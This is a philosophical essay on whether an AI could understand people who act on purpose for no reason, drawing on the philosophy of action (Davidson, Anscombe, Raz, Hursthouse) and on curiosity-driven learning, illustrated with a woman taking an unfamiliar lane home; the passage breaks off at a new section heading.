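# Can an AI understand why people act without a reason?

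## What acting without a reason means, and what understanding it could mean

People often act on purpose without being able to give a reason. They take an unfamiliar street, invent a game with no prize, kick a jammed door, or pick one of two identical tins. Philosophers of action disagree about whether such acts really lack reasons or only seem to. They also disagree about what it takes to understand another person's motives. This second dispute matters for artificial intelligence because an artificial agent may have quite different goals from the people whose behaviour it has to understand.

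A woman walking home from work turns down a lane she has never taken, at a corner she has passed hundreds of times. The lane is no shorter than her usual road and turns out to be no prettier. She meets nobody, finds nothing she can use, and gets home a few minutes late. When a friend asks why she went that way, she says "no reason" and means it.

An intentional action is something a person does knowingly and on purpose, unlike a slip or a reflex. The woman's turn into the lane was intentional in this sense, since she did not stumble into it or mistake it for her own street. Some philosophers use the term more narrowly. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, counts an action as intentional only if the person did it for a reason, but grants that the issue is largely one of definition. If the woman's answer is true, then by Alvarez's definition she acted voluntarily but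 not intentionally. The wider definition has the advantage of leaving open whether an intentional action can lack a reason.

### What "no reason" can mean

The word "reason" is used in at least three senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the person, and reasons that explain what happened. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, but her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. An explanation can also cite something the person was not considering. In a case from Alvarez, Fred gives money to charity because he is generous, but he does not have his generosity in mind when he gives.

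There is presumably some explanation of why the woman turned. Perhaps she was restless after a day indoors. She can accept that and still say she had "no reason", because she means only that she saw nothing in favor of taking the lane.

Even so, the reply is ambiguous in much the way that "because I wanted to" is. According to Alvarez, people use that phrase to tell the questioner to mind his own business, or to mean that nobody forced them, that they had no ulterior purpose, or that they simply felt like it. If the woman means that she had no ulterior purpose, she may still have turned for the sake of something she saw in the lane, such as its newness. If she simply felt like it, then on Alvarez's account she acted for no reason, although her feeling like it is still the reason *why* she turned.

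Her friend could press her for a reason. Alvarez considers the worry that a person under pressure can usually come up with something, such as that it was quirky or fun, and that calling this the reason she had all along would be mere stipulation. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, gives some reason to take this worry seriously. He argues that people explain their own behaviour with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others, and that this faculty smoothly supplies beliefs and desires even where none were at work. He argues from everyday cases and reports no new experiment. But if he is right, "I suppose I was curious", said only when she is asked for the third time, deserves less trust than it would normally get. An unprompted "no reason" perhaps deserves a little more, since it goes against the tendency to supply a reason.

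The woman's answer is still testimony, though, and a person can have a purpose without clearly knowing her reasons. Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* describes people who see the last bus about to leave and start to run. They may be unable to say whether they ran to reach the door in time or to get the driver to see them and wait, but they were clearly running for a purpose. If the woman had a motive she never noticed, she would give the same answer as if she had none.

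### Kinds of act that people call reasonless

People do some things only for the sake of doing them. A man walking to the station, for example, steps only on the dark paving stones, with no further aim. Ashvin Shah, in Scientific American's *The Point of Pointless Behaviors*, describes the same thing in small children, who squash a banana slice instead of eating it and splash the bathwater. Shah argues that this play is useful because the child learns how bananas and water behave and uses this knowledge later. But a behaviour's usefulness can differ from the child's aim, and a toddler squashing a banana is probably not trying to learn something for later use. Whether the man on the paving stones has a reason is disputed. Alvarez, who here follows Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), would say that if he wants to play the game for its own sake, he wants it for some feature he sees in it. "It's fun"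 is then a reason, and it ends the questioning.

Emotion produces a different kind of case, such as someone kicking a jammed front door while knowing that this will not open it. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse calls an action *arational* if it is intentional but done for no reason, and so is neither rational nor irrational. Her examples are actions driven by strong emotion. But emotion can also set off behavior that may not be intentional. Carruthers describes a hiker who bolts when a bear appears from behind a bush and says afterwards, "I was desperate to get to safety." On Carruthers's account, this explanation is false because an automatic urge to move took over before the hiker had decided anything. The person kicking the door, by contrast, knows what she is doing and could probably stop.

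A shopper who wants tomatoes has a good reason to take a tin, but no reason to take one of several identical tins over another. Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, calls this *picking*, as opposed to choosing, and illustrates it with a bowl of identical sweets from which a guest may take only one. In picking, the preferences balance exactly. She warns against equating this with triviality, since preferences between weighty options can balance too. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, adds that picking is often sensible because it is easier than choosing. The woman who took the lane was picking only if her preferences between her two ways home were evenly balanced. That seems unlikely, because she had taken the same road hundreds of times and something led her to leave it this time.

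Fidgeting and habit are more automatic. A person on the telephone doodles or crosses and uncrosses her legs, often hardly noticing. Some fidgeting is deliberate, though. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, imagines someone who drums her fingers on a table idly but intentionally, and who knows both that she is drumming and that she is not doing it *for* anything. Habits, unlike fidgets, were originally formed for reasons. In Carruthers' example, a man comes down in the morning and grinds coffee beans because being in the kitchen triggers the routine, though he formed it because he wanted coffee. A habit can also be triggered when its original reason is absent, as when someone goes into the bathroom in the afternoon to fetch nail scissors and finds herself brushing her teeth. The woman in the lane was breaking a habit, so habit, at least, cannot explain what she did.

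Purely random action is rarer than it sounds. A walker who tosses a coin at the corner and goes left on heads has gone left by chance, but he tossed the coin on purpose and may have had a reason to, such as wanting to stop hesitating. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* accordingly distinguishes picking from tossing a coin, and also from acting on a hunch or on brute desire. But if the woman had turned because of a random event in her nervous system, unrelated to her mood or wants, it would be doubtful whether she had turned on purpose.

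### Irrational acts that do have a reason

A smoker who lights another cigarette while thinking she should stop does have a reason, though people call this senseless too. The cigarette is pleasant and steadies her, and she would say so if asked. But she thinks her reasons for stopping are better. *What in the world is weakness of will?* describes such a smoker, who sincerely admits that it is not best for her to go on smoking yet has no plan to quit, and classes her as *akratic*. The word comes from the Greek for a lack of mastery, and philosophers use it for people who act against their own judgement.

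Tappolet, in *Weakness of Will*, sets out the standard definition, which Donald Davidson gave in 1970. A person who does *x* acts akratically if and only if

(a) she does *x* intentionally,

(b) she believes that some alternative, *y*, is open to her, and

(c) she judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *y* than *x*.

Tappolet uses an example from Michael Bratman, in which a man named Sam is sitting by a bottle of wine late at night. Another glass would be pleasant and make him feel better, but it would also give him a headache, and he has an important task the next day. He judges that it would be better to abstain, but pours another glass anyway. Philosophers since Socrates have puzzled over how anyone can do this freely and knowingly. No one in this dispute has to suppose that Sam had no reason to drink. According to *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014),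 Davidson and Bratman both hold that every action rests on a judgement about what the person has *some* reason to do, which may differ from the person's judgement about what they have *most* reason to do.

The woman in the lane meets conditions (a) and (b) because she knew what she was doing and knew she could have walked straight on. She fails (c) because she did not think that walking straight on would be better, so she was not acting against her own judgment. Her act may lack a reason without being irrational in Davidson's way. Sam's act is irrational in that way even though he could say what was good about the wine.

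Acting against one's judgement may not always be irrational overall. Tappolet reports Robert Audi's argument that the judgement itself can be out of line with what the person believes and wants, so that the act she condemns suits her better than the one she approves. "Irrational" also has a second use, common in economics and psychology, for behaviour that departs systematically from some stated standard of good choice. Whether behaviour is irrational in this sense always depends on what the standard leaves out. If the standard includes only time, the detour is a small mistake, and a regular taste for detours is a systematic one. If the standard also gives some weight to the walk itself, the mistake may disappear.

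### Four things "understand" can mean

"Understand" is at least as loose a word as "reason". On a common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) takes as its starting point, understanding means grasping connections. Someone who understands why the coffee spilled connects the spill with the knee that knocked the table. A human action has several connections to grasp, and an observer can grasp some and miss others.

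The easiest thing for an AI to do is predict the act. Suppose a navigation app has recorded the woman's walks for two years, and she leaves her usual road on about one dry evening in ten, mostly late in the week. A program could use those figures to forecast her detours fairly well, although they don't include what she saw in the lane, or whether she saw anything.

Real behaviour of the tin-picking kind is predictable in this way. *Choices from Identical Options* describes six studies of people choosing among identical things. When a supermarket product stood in four rows, shoppers took 71% of their purchases from the middle two, where an even spread would have given 50%. People also avoided the ends when they picked a bathroom stall or a box to mark on a questionnaire. The pattern reversed for routes of equal length with the same number of turns. In mazes, on maps and on foot around a campus,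 people avoided the middle routes and most often chose the last one available. Such effects vary a good deal with the setting. Bar-Hillel notes in *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays* that dishes do better at the beginning or end of a restaurant menu, while answers in a multiple-choice test are more popular in the middle. An observer who knew the pattern for a given setting could predict shoppers' choices better than chance, even though the shoppers have no reason to prefer one tin to the next.

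Explaining what caused the act takes more, because the observer has to know what the act depended on, and so what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the observer would need to know whether the woman would have turned in the rain, or after a better night's sleep. For the tins and the routes, the researchers explored the idea that people fall into whatever pattern takes the least mental effort. This is a possible cause, but a shopper is unlikely to have considered it.

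We can know everything that caused an action and still find it baffling. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on reasons for action adapts a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees nothing good about doing so. An observer who knows about the disposition knows the cause, but can't find anything that made the act attractive to him. Seeing what made an act attractive is a third thing "understand" can mean. According to Alvarez, Anscombe called this a *desirability characteristic*, a feature the person takes the thing to have that makes it desirable in her eyes. For the lane, it might be that it was new, or that nobody expected her to go there.

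Seeing the attraction of an action does not obviously require approving of it. Alvarez mentions people who do something bad for the thrill, and a reader can see that the thrill draws them while thinking that they shouldn't do it. Stephen Grimm has a more demanding notion of understanding people, which involves a kind of taking-to-be-good as well as a grasp of causes and structure. Morales criticises this notion in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*. But if the woman really saw nothing attractive in the lane, an observer who reports this has understood her correctly and missed nothing.

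The last sense of understanding is knowing what the pull feels like. A man who has never smoked can learn that cigarettes calm people down, and so see what draws them, without knowing how the craving feels. Knowing the feeling does little to help with prediction. Someone who often wanders off her own route knows the pull well but can't tell on which evening the woman will give in to it. She may also be too quick to say "I do that too", and may be supplying a motive of her own. The philosopher Henk de Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and holds that a person can have either without the other.

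### Agents with different values

An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake. People differ in their values, and a friend who hates walking may find the detour silly. But she has probably spent an afternoon on something pointless herself and can reason by analogy from that. The philosophical difficulty arises with an agent that has no wants of that sort, and so has nothing to draw an analogy from.

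A program that plans delivery routes and scores them only by arrival time would be a clear example. Turning down the lane would only lower a route's score by adding a few minutes. Shah describes another example, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s. Schmidhuber's artificial agent receives an internally generated reward whenever it gets better at predicting the results of its actions. If it finds that a button turns on a light, it keeps pressing the button until its predictions stop improving, and then its motivation fades. On a walk, such an agent would probably turn down the lane too, and would lose interest once it had learned what was there. From the street, its behaviour would look just like the woman's. But it would be following a rule written by its designer, and that rule doesn't include whims or the enjoyment of a walk. We can't tell from the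 matching behaviour whether the woman was moved by fundamentally the same thing.

A large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, is a much less clear example of an agent with different values. People wrote much of that text, including a great deal about boredom, wandering and whims, so a model that gives a convincing account of the lane may be drawing on human descriptions of human motives. It may have picked up something like the wants along with the words, in which case its values are not different in the way that matters. Or it may want nothing at all, and then it is not an agent with different values either. Its success would be evidence about what someone can learn from human testimony, but would not show what an agent could work out if its wants did not come from ours.

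Views about the lane differ on two questions. The first is whether such acts have hidden reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces the modern form of the belief and desire account to Davidson. On this account, an intentional action comes from something the person wanted and a belief about how to get it, so the woman wanted something even if she cannot name it. Hursthouse denies that this holds for every intentional action. Anscombe also accepted "for no particular reason" as a possible answer to why someone acted, though she thought intentional action would not exist if that were the only answer anyone ever gave. The second question is whether an observer has to share a motive, or at least be capable of sharing it, to understand it. If so, later versions of the delivery program could predict the woman's turn and trace its causes without understanding why she made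 it. Otherwise, they would only need to find out what attracted her to the lane, if anything did.

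## The view that every deliberate act has a goal

The woman in the lane said she had no reason to turn, but many philosophers would reply that she had a small one. They can say this without accusing her of lying or supposing that she thought about it first.

### A want and a belief

The modern version of this reply comes from a 1963 paper that Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. On his account, anyone who does something for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. He calls the attitude a *pro attitude*, and the attitude and belief together the *primary reason*. A pro attitude can be a moral principle or a lifelong taste, but also a passing fancy that prompts a single act.

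A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but his wanting light explains only why he flipped the switch. Similarly, the woman may have had a reason to walk somewhere new but no reason to get home late, although she did both by taking the lane.

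Davidson also argues that the primary reason *causes* the action. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the woman had been meaning for weeks to check whether the lane had a postbox, but that evening she had forgotten about it and turned because she was restless. Her plan to look for a postbox would make sense of her turn but would not have caused it.

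Davidson takes the answer "for no reason" to mean that there was no further reason besides wanting to do it. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* classes acting on a bare impulse as acting for no reason, so this dispute is partly about whether a bare want counts as a reason. Davidson concedes that we learn very little from such a want.

He later gave up part of this theory. He had expected to explain intending in terms of acting with an intention, but came to think that intending was more basic. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief. Critics object that such a pair can't explain, for instance, why people who do something on purpose normally believe they are doing it. The lane example doesn't depend on this dispute, because the view requires only that some want of hers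 helped to cause the turn.

### Acting for what seems good

A much older thesis, known as the *guise of the good*, is that a person can want something, or do it intentionally, only if and because it seems good to them in some respect (Orsi, *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*). Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, cites Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant among its supporters, along with Anscombe and Davidson in the twentieth century.

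Davidson supports this view, but one of his own examples fits it awkwardly. He imagines a man with a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint who never thinks it would be worth doing, even when he gives in. Yet Davidson also holds that whenever people act for a reason there is, from their own point of view, "something to be said for the action".

Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, first sets the thesis out like this:

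1. People perform intentional actions for reasons, as they see those reasons.
2. Stating the intention behind an action identifies central features of those reasons.
3. A reason for an action is a fact that shows the action to have some value.
4. So people act intentionally in, and because of, a belief that there is some good in what they do.

Raz's argument for this view starts from Anscombe's point that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. This knowledge isn't enough to make something an intentional action, since a man who slips on ice knows that he is falling. Raz argues that in intentional action, people's beliefs about the action also lead them to do it and guide them through it. This suggests that, given those beliefs, they approve of the action, which requires seeing something in it to approve of.

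Raz tests the thesis on Johnny, a grown man who sits in the bath, declares that he is a fish and slaps the water with his palm. When asked why, Johnny says that this is what fish do. The idea that his splashing had some value may puzzle him, but Raz thinks that he believes it anyway, and that the obvious good in splashing is that it's fun. Johnny can believe this without having the philosopher's very broad concept of "good" and without thinking about the belief while he splashes. Raz points out that he himself believes his mother was thirty when he was born, though he last thought about it some twenty years ago.

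The woman may be in the same position as Johnny. If she took the lane because she had never been down it, she may not count that as a reason.

Raz thinks some intentional acts have no purpose, such as idly running a hand through one's hair while deep in thought. He therefore limits the thesis to actions that come from the kind of intention a person can also have while doing something else, as when someone at lunch intends to finish a paper. He treats idle acts as marginal cases because the person hardly attends to them and would not mind if they failed, and he says something similar about kicking things in anger. The woman's walk probably falls under the restricted thesis, because she had to watch where she was going and the turn took her somewhere.

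Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the person this view describes is "a square", with no room for silliness or perversity. His main argument compares desire with belief. Someone who believes a thing regards it as true, but so, in a way, does someone who fantasises about it. Belief differs because the believer is trying to get the truth right. Someone who desires a thing regards it as something to bring about. This would be a judgement of value only if the person were also trying to get right what is really worth bringing about, and Velleman sees no reason to think desire works that way. He does note that people can wish for the impossible, and can hope for something that already seems to be the case, but can't desire either. He concludes that desire aims at what is attainable, whether or not it is good.

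For Velleman, playfulness is partly a tendency to want things that one sees as having no particular value. He also describes a man in despair who smashes crockery *because* doing so is worthless. The man would avoid it if he thought it was a good way to feel better. Bernard Williams had a related worry, as Orsi reconstructs it, that going from wanting something to thinking of it as good takes an extra step.

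The disagreement seems slight in the case of play, since a man who splashes because it is fun sees some appeal in splashing, whatever he would call it. Despair is a harder case for Raz. He allows that people sometimes choose an action because it is bad or worthless, but treats such cases as deviations that do not refute the thesis. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* offers some support for the thesis. If a person claims to want something because it will be boring or humiliating, we either imagine some good that she expects from it or remain baffled, and critics of the thesis need to explain why we are baffled.

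A person can have a goal in acting deliberately without thinking the goal good. Velleman's despairing man wants to smash plates and believes that throwing them will do it, which is all that Davidson's account requires. The view is therefore easiest to defend if it requires only that the person want something, whether or not they think it good. But it then has to count some very odd wants as goals, such as that of Quinn's man, who turns on a radio but sees nothing good about doing so.

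### Curiosity as a desire for knowledge

Curiosity is the obvious want to attribute to the woman. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, argues that curiosity is an intrinsic desire for knowledge, so curious creatures want knowledge for its own sake and not only because it helps them get food or stay safe. Much of her evidence concerns animals. In one old experiment, rats that had gone without food for 24 hours returned to cages with fresh bedding and ignored the food in plain view until they had explored the bedding. In another, rhesus monkeys kept working at a puzzle of six catches, clasps and levers until they could open it reliably, although it plainly held no food.

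Nagel cites the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's argument that exploration and play appear too early in life to be explained by a learned association with food. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty will also cross a floor that gives them painful shocks to reach somewhere new.

If curiosity is a desire of this kind, the woman fits Davidson's pattern easily. She wanted to know what was down the lane and believed she could find out by walking down it. It doesn't matter that she had no use for the answer. It also doesn't matter that she had passed the corner hundreds of times, because curiosity about a thing can grow even if the thing never changes. Nagel's example is a sealed envelope that someone has promised not to open. After three days on the hall table, the envelope looks the same, but the person is more curious than ever about what is in it.

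Carruthers objects that an animal can't want knowledge if it has no concept of knowledge. On his view, a lost bee circles because of a question about the world, such as where the hive is, and it needs no model of its own mind for that. Nagel replies that surprise can lead an animal to seek knowledge without having the concept. Animals learn by correcting their predictions, so they learn when something surprises them. If surprise is itself rewarding, an animal will seek out situations where it is likely to learn, even if it doesn't know it is learning. The woman does have the concept of knowledge, but if Nagel is right, she could still have acted from curiosity without thinking "I want to know what's there", and so might not mention curiosity when her friend asks.

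In the lecture *Knowledge and surprise* (2023), Nagel uses a video game to explain why evolution might produce a desire for useless knowledge. To reach the first reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to follow one precise path over ladders and ropes and jump over a skull. A program that pressed buttons at random would get there about once in 500,000 attempts. Programs that are also rewarded for exploring do well at the game, because they have something to pursue in the meantime. Similarly, in nature, food and safety are sparse, and much of what an animal learns becomes useful only much later, if ever. This explains why animals might have become curious, but it doesn't make the later benefit part of the woman's aim.

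### Adding novelty to the sum

Programs of this kind learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. The designer can make one curious by giving it an *intrinsic reward*, such as the internal reward that Schmidhuber's agent gets for improving its predictions, or one for meeting something new. The designer adds this to the payoff from outside:

total reward = outside reward + weight × intrinsic reward

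Nagel mentions a simple form of intrinsic reward that gives the program a bonus for visiting places it has seldom visited. The weight sets how much novelty counts compared with everything else.

We can apply this formula to the lane with some invented numbers. The woman's usual road scores 0, and the extra minutes in the lane subtract 0.6, so the outside reward for taking it is −0.6. The intrinsic reward is a novelty bonus of 1 divided by the square root of the visit number, and the weight is 1.

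| Visit to the lane | Outside reward | Novelty bonus | Total | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | turns in |
| Second | −0.6 | 0.71 | 0.11 | turns in |
| Third | −0.6 | 0.58 | −0.02 | walks on |

She goes down the lane twice. The third time, the bonus no longer outweighs the delay, so she keeps to her usual road. A route planner that scores only arrival time gives the bonus a weight of zero, so the lane scores −0.6 every time and the planner never takes it.

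More generally, she will turn in as long as the visit number is less than (weight ÷ cost)². With a weight of 1 and a cost of 0.6, the limit is about 2.8, so she goes twice. If rain raised the cost to 0.8 from the start, the limit would drop to about 1.6 and she would go once. With a cost of 0.3, she would go eleven times.

The example simplifies by treating every walk as a separate choice. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller model, in which an agent estimates how much outside reward and how much intrinsic reward each action will eventually lead to, then takes a weighted sum of the two. A higher sum makes an action more likely but not certain. A woman who chose this way might skip the lane on her second evening and try it on her fifth, but her visits would still tend to become less frequent.

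### Saving time and attention

Other acts look pointless because the person has not bothered to work out what would be best, which takes limited time and attention. *Resource rationality* is the idea that many apparent errors are good uses of that time and attention. On this approach, the value of a way of deciding is the average value of the choices it leads to, minus the value of the time and attention it uses.

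Suppose a shopper faces twelve kinds of jam. If she read every label, she would choose a jar worth, on average, 20 pence more to her. But reading them takes two minutes, which she values at 50 pence. She does better by 30 pence if she takes the first decent jar she sees, even though she will often miss one she would have liked more. An observer who considered only the jam, and not her time, would call this a mistake.

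The woman's habit of walking home the same way makes sense on similar grounds, because it spares her from planning a route every evening. But if she never left her usual road, she would never find a better one. Nagel describes a program that handles this problem with a simple rule. It usually takes the action that has worked best so far, but a small percentage of the time it takes one at random. If the woman followed a rule like that, there might be no reason to turn at a particular corner on a particular evening, but there would still be a reason to take an occasional random turn. It is less clear whether this gives *her* a goal, because she may follow the rule without having adopted it for any purpose.

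The approach is also weak in that almost any blunder looks sensible if one assumes that thinking would have taken enough time or effort. To test such an explanation, researchers have to change the stakes or the time available and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the jars cost £50 each and the shopper had an hour to spare, she should start reading labels. If she still grabbed the first jar, the effort of reading would be a poor explanation for her choice.

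Resource rationality also does little to explain why Sam poured another glass of wine against his own judgement, since he had already done his thinking. Davidson's explanation is that the want with the most power to cause an action need not be the one the person thinks gives the best reason for it. Sam still has a goal, though it isn't the one he endorses.

### What an AI would have to find

If every deliberate act has a goal, an observer who finds such an act senseless has missed something the person wanted. To understand the act, an AI would then have to identify what that was.

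The route planner recorded the woman's evening as "arrived four minutes late". That doesn't describe anything she wanted, so the planner has to find a better description, such as "walked somewhere new". It then has to estimate how much she values newness and check that estimate against her other walks. It would add a term for newness to its model of her and could leave its own scoring unchanged. Davidson's account doesn't obviously require an observer to want what the other person wants.

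Davidson insists that to explain an action we have to indicate what about it appealed to the person, not merely report that it did. The planner could learn to add a bonus of 0.7 whenever the woman passes this lane, and so match her behaviour fairly well. But it would have found the missing term only when it could connect the bonus with some feature of the lane, such as its being quiet or new to her.

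### Can someone invent a want for any act?

Many people find this view too easy, because a defender could name a want to match whatever the woman did. The defender could say that she wanted novelty if she turned into the lane, familiarity if she walked past, or just to stand at the corner if she stood there for ten minutes. An explanation that would fit anything she did doesn't explain why she did one thing rather than another.

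The psychologists Murayama and Jach (2024) make a similar complaint about their own field in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*. They point out that researchers often treat a high-level motive as the cause of a wide range of behaviour without explaining what the motive is or how it produces the behaviour. They call this the black-box problem. The explanation "She did it out of curiosity" can easily have this problem.

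Raz considers the charge that his thesis verifies itself, since sometimes the main evidence that Johnny saw some good in splashing is that he splashed on purpose. He replies that this does not refute the thesis. If we know that Johnny believes his brother is a bachelor, we can conclude without separate evidence that he believes his brother is unmarried. As Raz acknowledges, the comparison works only for someone who already accepts the thesis. As a safeguard, he adds that we should not attribute a belief on the basis of one indicator alone. In Johnny's case, there is a plausible belief to attribute, that splashing is fun, and no rival explanation. When a kleptomaniac walks out of a shop with a tin of gherkins, there is a rival explanation, and Raz accepts that she may have seen no reason to take the tin.

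Yao (2019) argues in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* that if the guise of the good is to separate motives we can make sense of from motives we can't, it has to restrict what people can desire, rather than be a purely formal rule that any object would satisfy. Yao thinks the view's defenders are right to look for such restrictions but wrong to claim that we always desire what appears good.

The best reply to the objection is to require that a proposed want predict something besides the act that suggested it. "She wanted to go down that lane that evening" fails, because nothing else follows from it. The novelty bonus meets this requirement. If the woman goes down the lane twice and then stops, and the lane carries a penalty of 0.6, her weight for novelty must lie between about 0.85 and 1.04. If a second unfamiliar lane carries a penalty of only 0.4, the same range predicts that she will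 go down it four, five or six times and then stop. She could easily prove this wrong by going only once, or by going every week for a year.

Rival wants also lead to different predictions. If she likes the quiet, she should keep visiting as often until the lane gets noisy. A friend's photographs should reduce her wish to go more if she wants to know what is there than if she likes being somewhere new. Researchers can test rival wants against real choices. Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted several intrinsic rewards to some participants' behaviour and scored each on how well it predicted the behaviour of the rest. They describe the winning model as a way of summarising thousands of actions in about thirty numbers, and don't claim that it is the process in people's heads. A want that passes this test is still a hypothesis about the person's motive, but some behaviour would have counted against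 it.

The lane in the worked example was just as new to the woman on every earlier evening she walked past it, so with those numbers she should have turned in the first time she saw it. Instead, she passed it hundreds of times. Something must have changed, and a defender can suggest that restlessness made her give novelty more weight, or that leaving work early made the detour less inconvenient. Her curiosity may also have been building, as it does with Nagel's envelope, though the novelty bonus in the example doesn't allow for that. Each suggestion can be checked. If leaving early was the cause, for instance, her other detours should cluster on days when she left early. But if the defender says only that novelty must have mattered more to her that evening, and offers no other sign of it, this is the kind of invention that the objection is about.

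The test needs more than one act. Davidson allows that a fancy may move a person once and never again. Such a fancy could be real, but nobody could check it against anything else the person did. If the woman never takes another detour, "she wanted to" adds very little to "she did it on purpose".

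## The view that some deliberate acts have no reason

Some philosophers would accept the woman's answer and say that she turned into the lane on purpose but for no reason, rather than look for a small or unnoticed want behind the turn.

### "For no particular reason" as an answer

Anscombe holds that an action can be intentional even if the person had no particular reason for it. She defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. A man who replies "for no particular reason" has answered the question, whereas one who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" has rejected it, and what he did was not intentional. She compares this to asking how much money someone has in his pocket, where "none" is a good answer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* also points out that she says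 an intentional action is subject to the question, which doesn't guarantee an answer.

O'Brien doubts Anscombe's comparison with the question "How much money is in your pocket?" The answer to that question is an amount, and zero is an amount. An answer to "Why are you raising your hand?" would be something like "to stretch" or "to catch my friend's attention", and "no reason" isn't an answer of that kind. Someone who says it is correcting the questioner, like someone who replies "I didn't steal the tarts!" when asked why they stole them. But O'Brien agrees with Anscombe that the person raising her hand, like someone idly drumming their fingers, may be acting intentionally. O'Brien suggests that we expect reasons from adults because they can weigh pros and cons and usually do. An idle act is unusual for someone with those abilities, but it isn't defective as an action.

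So the two philosophers disagree about whether the woman's friend asked a sound question, but not about whether "no reason" could be true.

Anscombe says people can always answer that they acted for no particular reason, but this answer doesn't always make sense, because sometimes we can't understand the person who gives it. Her example is a man who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. If he said he did it for no particular reason, we would think he was joking or hiding something. We would accept the same answer much more readily from someone who took a few minutes' detour on the way home.

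Kirwin points out that people who say they had no reason can mean different things. Someone who smashes a plate may say, "I didn't do it for a reason. I did it because I was angry." Someone who brushes her fingers along a wall as she passes, without wanting to learn how it feels, does so for no particular reason and without anger. The woman in the lane seems closer to the person touching the wall, though philosophers have argued much more about the plate case.

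### Hursthouse's argument about emotion

Hursthouse published her argument in 1991. Her examples include kicking a door in anger, jumping up and down for joy, rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief, and covering one's face in the dark out of shame. As Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, set out her view, most acts of these types, though not necessarily all, meet three conditions:

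1. The person acts intentionally.
2. The person does not act for a reason, where a reason is a desire together with a belief that the act is a means to something the person values.
3. The person would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion.

She argues against the belief and desire account of action, in particular the part about belief. She grants that such people usually want to do what they do.

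In her best-known case, Jane feels a wave of hatred for Joan, tears at a photograph of her and gouges out the eyes. On the belief and desire account, Jane must believe something that makes this worth doing. The belief might be that it will hurt Joan, but that is absurd, and Jane knows it won't. It might be that it will make Jane feel better. Some people do hit a pillow for that reason, but someone in a rage usually hasn't thought about how to calm down, and Jane may feel worse afterwards. Or she might want to express her hatred, though she has nobody there to express it to.

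Hursthouse allows that a belief of this last kind is sometimes present. Scarantino and Nielsen give the example of a parent who rumples a child's hair, believing that this expresses love. That parent has an ordinary reason. But Hursthouse argues that many parents rumple their children's hair without any such belief, and that our only ground for attributing one to them is that the theory needs it.

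The third condition keeps these acts from being a mystery. Jane's hatred explains why she attacked the photograph, and why a photograph of a stranger would not have been a substitute. On Hursthouse's view, once we know about the hatred, we don't need to look for a purpose as well.

### The reply, and a reply to it

Michael Smith and Peter Goldie defend the belief and desire account. Smith explains Jane's act with a plainer belief: she wants to gouge the eyes out of the photograph, and she believes that digging her nails in at this spot will do it. That belief isn't absurd, and she does seem to need it, because if she thought the photograph was in another drawer, she would open that drawer. Her hatred explains why she has the desire. Goldie gives imagination a larger part. He says Jane would like to scratch Joan's own face, and attacking the picture satisfies that wish in imagination.

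Smith is surely right that Jane has a belief of this kind, but it is a belief about *how* to gouge the photograph, and Hursthouse was asking what the gouging was *for*. Anyone who moves on purpose, even a person idly drumming her fingers, has some belief about how to make the movement. If that is enough for a reason, then nobody ever acts intentionally without one, but we also learn almost nothing about Jane from hearing that she had a reason.

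Scarantino and Nielsen go further and argue that belief and desire pairs are neither sufficient nor necessary to cause emotional actions. A props assistant who needs a damaged photograph for a film scene can illustrate the claim that they aren't sufficient. Like Jane, she wants to gouge out the eyes and believes that her nails will do it, but she works neatly, checks the result and stops when it looks right. She and Jane share the desire and the belief that Smith describes, so something else must explain the difference between them, and the obvious candidate is Jane's hatred.

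For the second half, Scarantino and Nielsen draw on studies of animals. When something blocks an animal's motive, or two motives conflict, the animal may do something that serves none of these motives. For example, a bird torn between attacking and fleeing may start to preen. Biologists call this *displacement behaviour*. Scarantino and Nielsen think that some of Hursthouse's cases are like this, while others are means to an end after all. Kicking a jammed door could well be displacement, since the person badly wants to get in and can't.

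If they are right, arational actions don't form a single kind, and no single argument can settle all of Hursthouse's cases. The comparison with animals could also undermine her view. A preening bird may not be doing anything intentionally, and if the person at the door is like the bird, her kick fails the first condition. In *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, Bloom defends Davidson by arguing that each supposed arational action either fits Davidson's account or is unintentional. Some outbursts probably are unintentional. But a person who kicks the door, sees a neighbour watching and stops at once has shown considerable control over what she was doing, even though she didn't think kicking would achieve anything.

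### Picking between equal options

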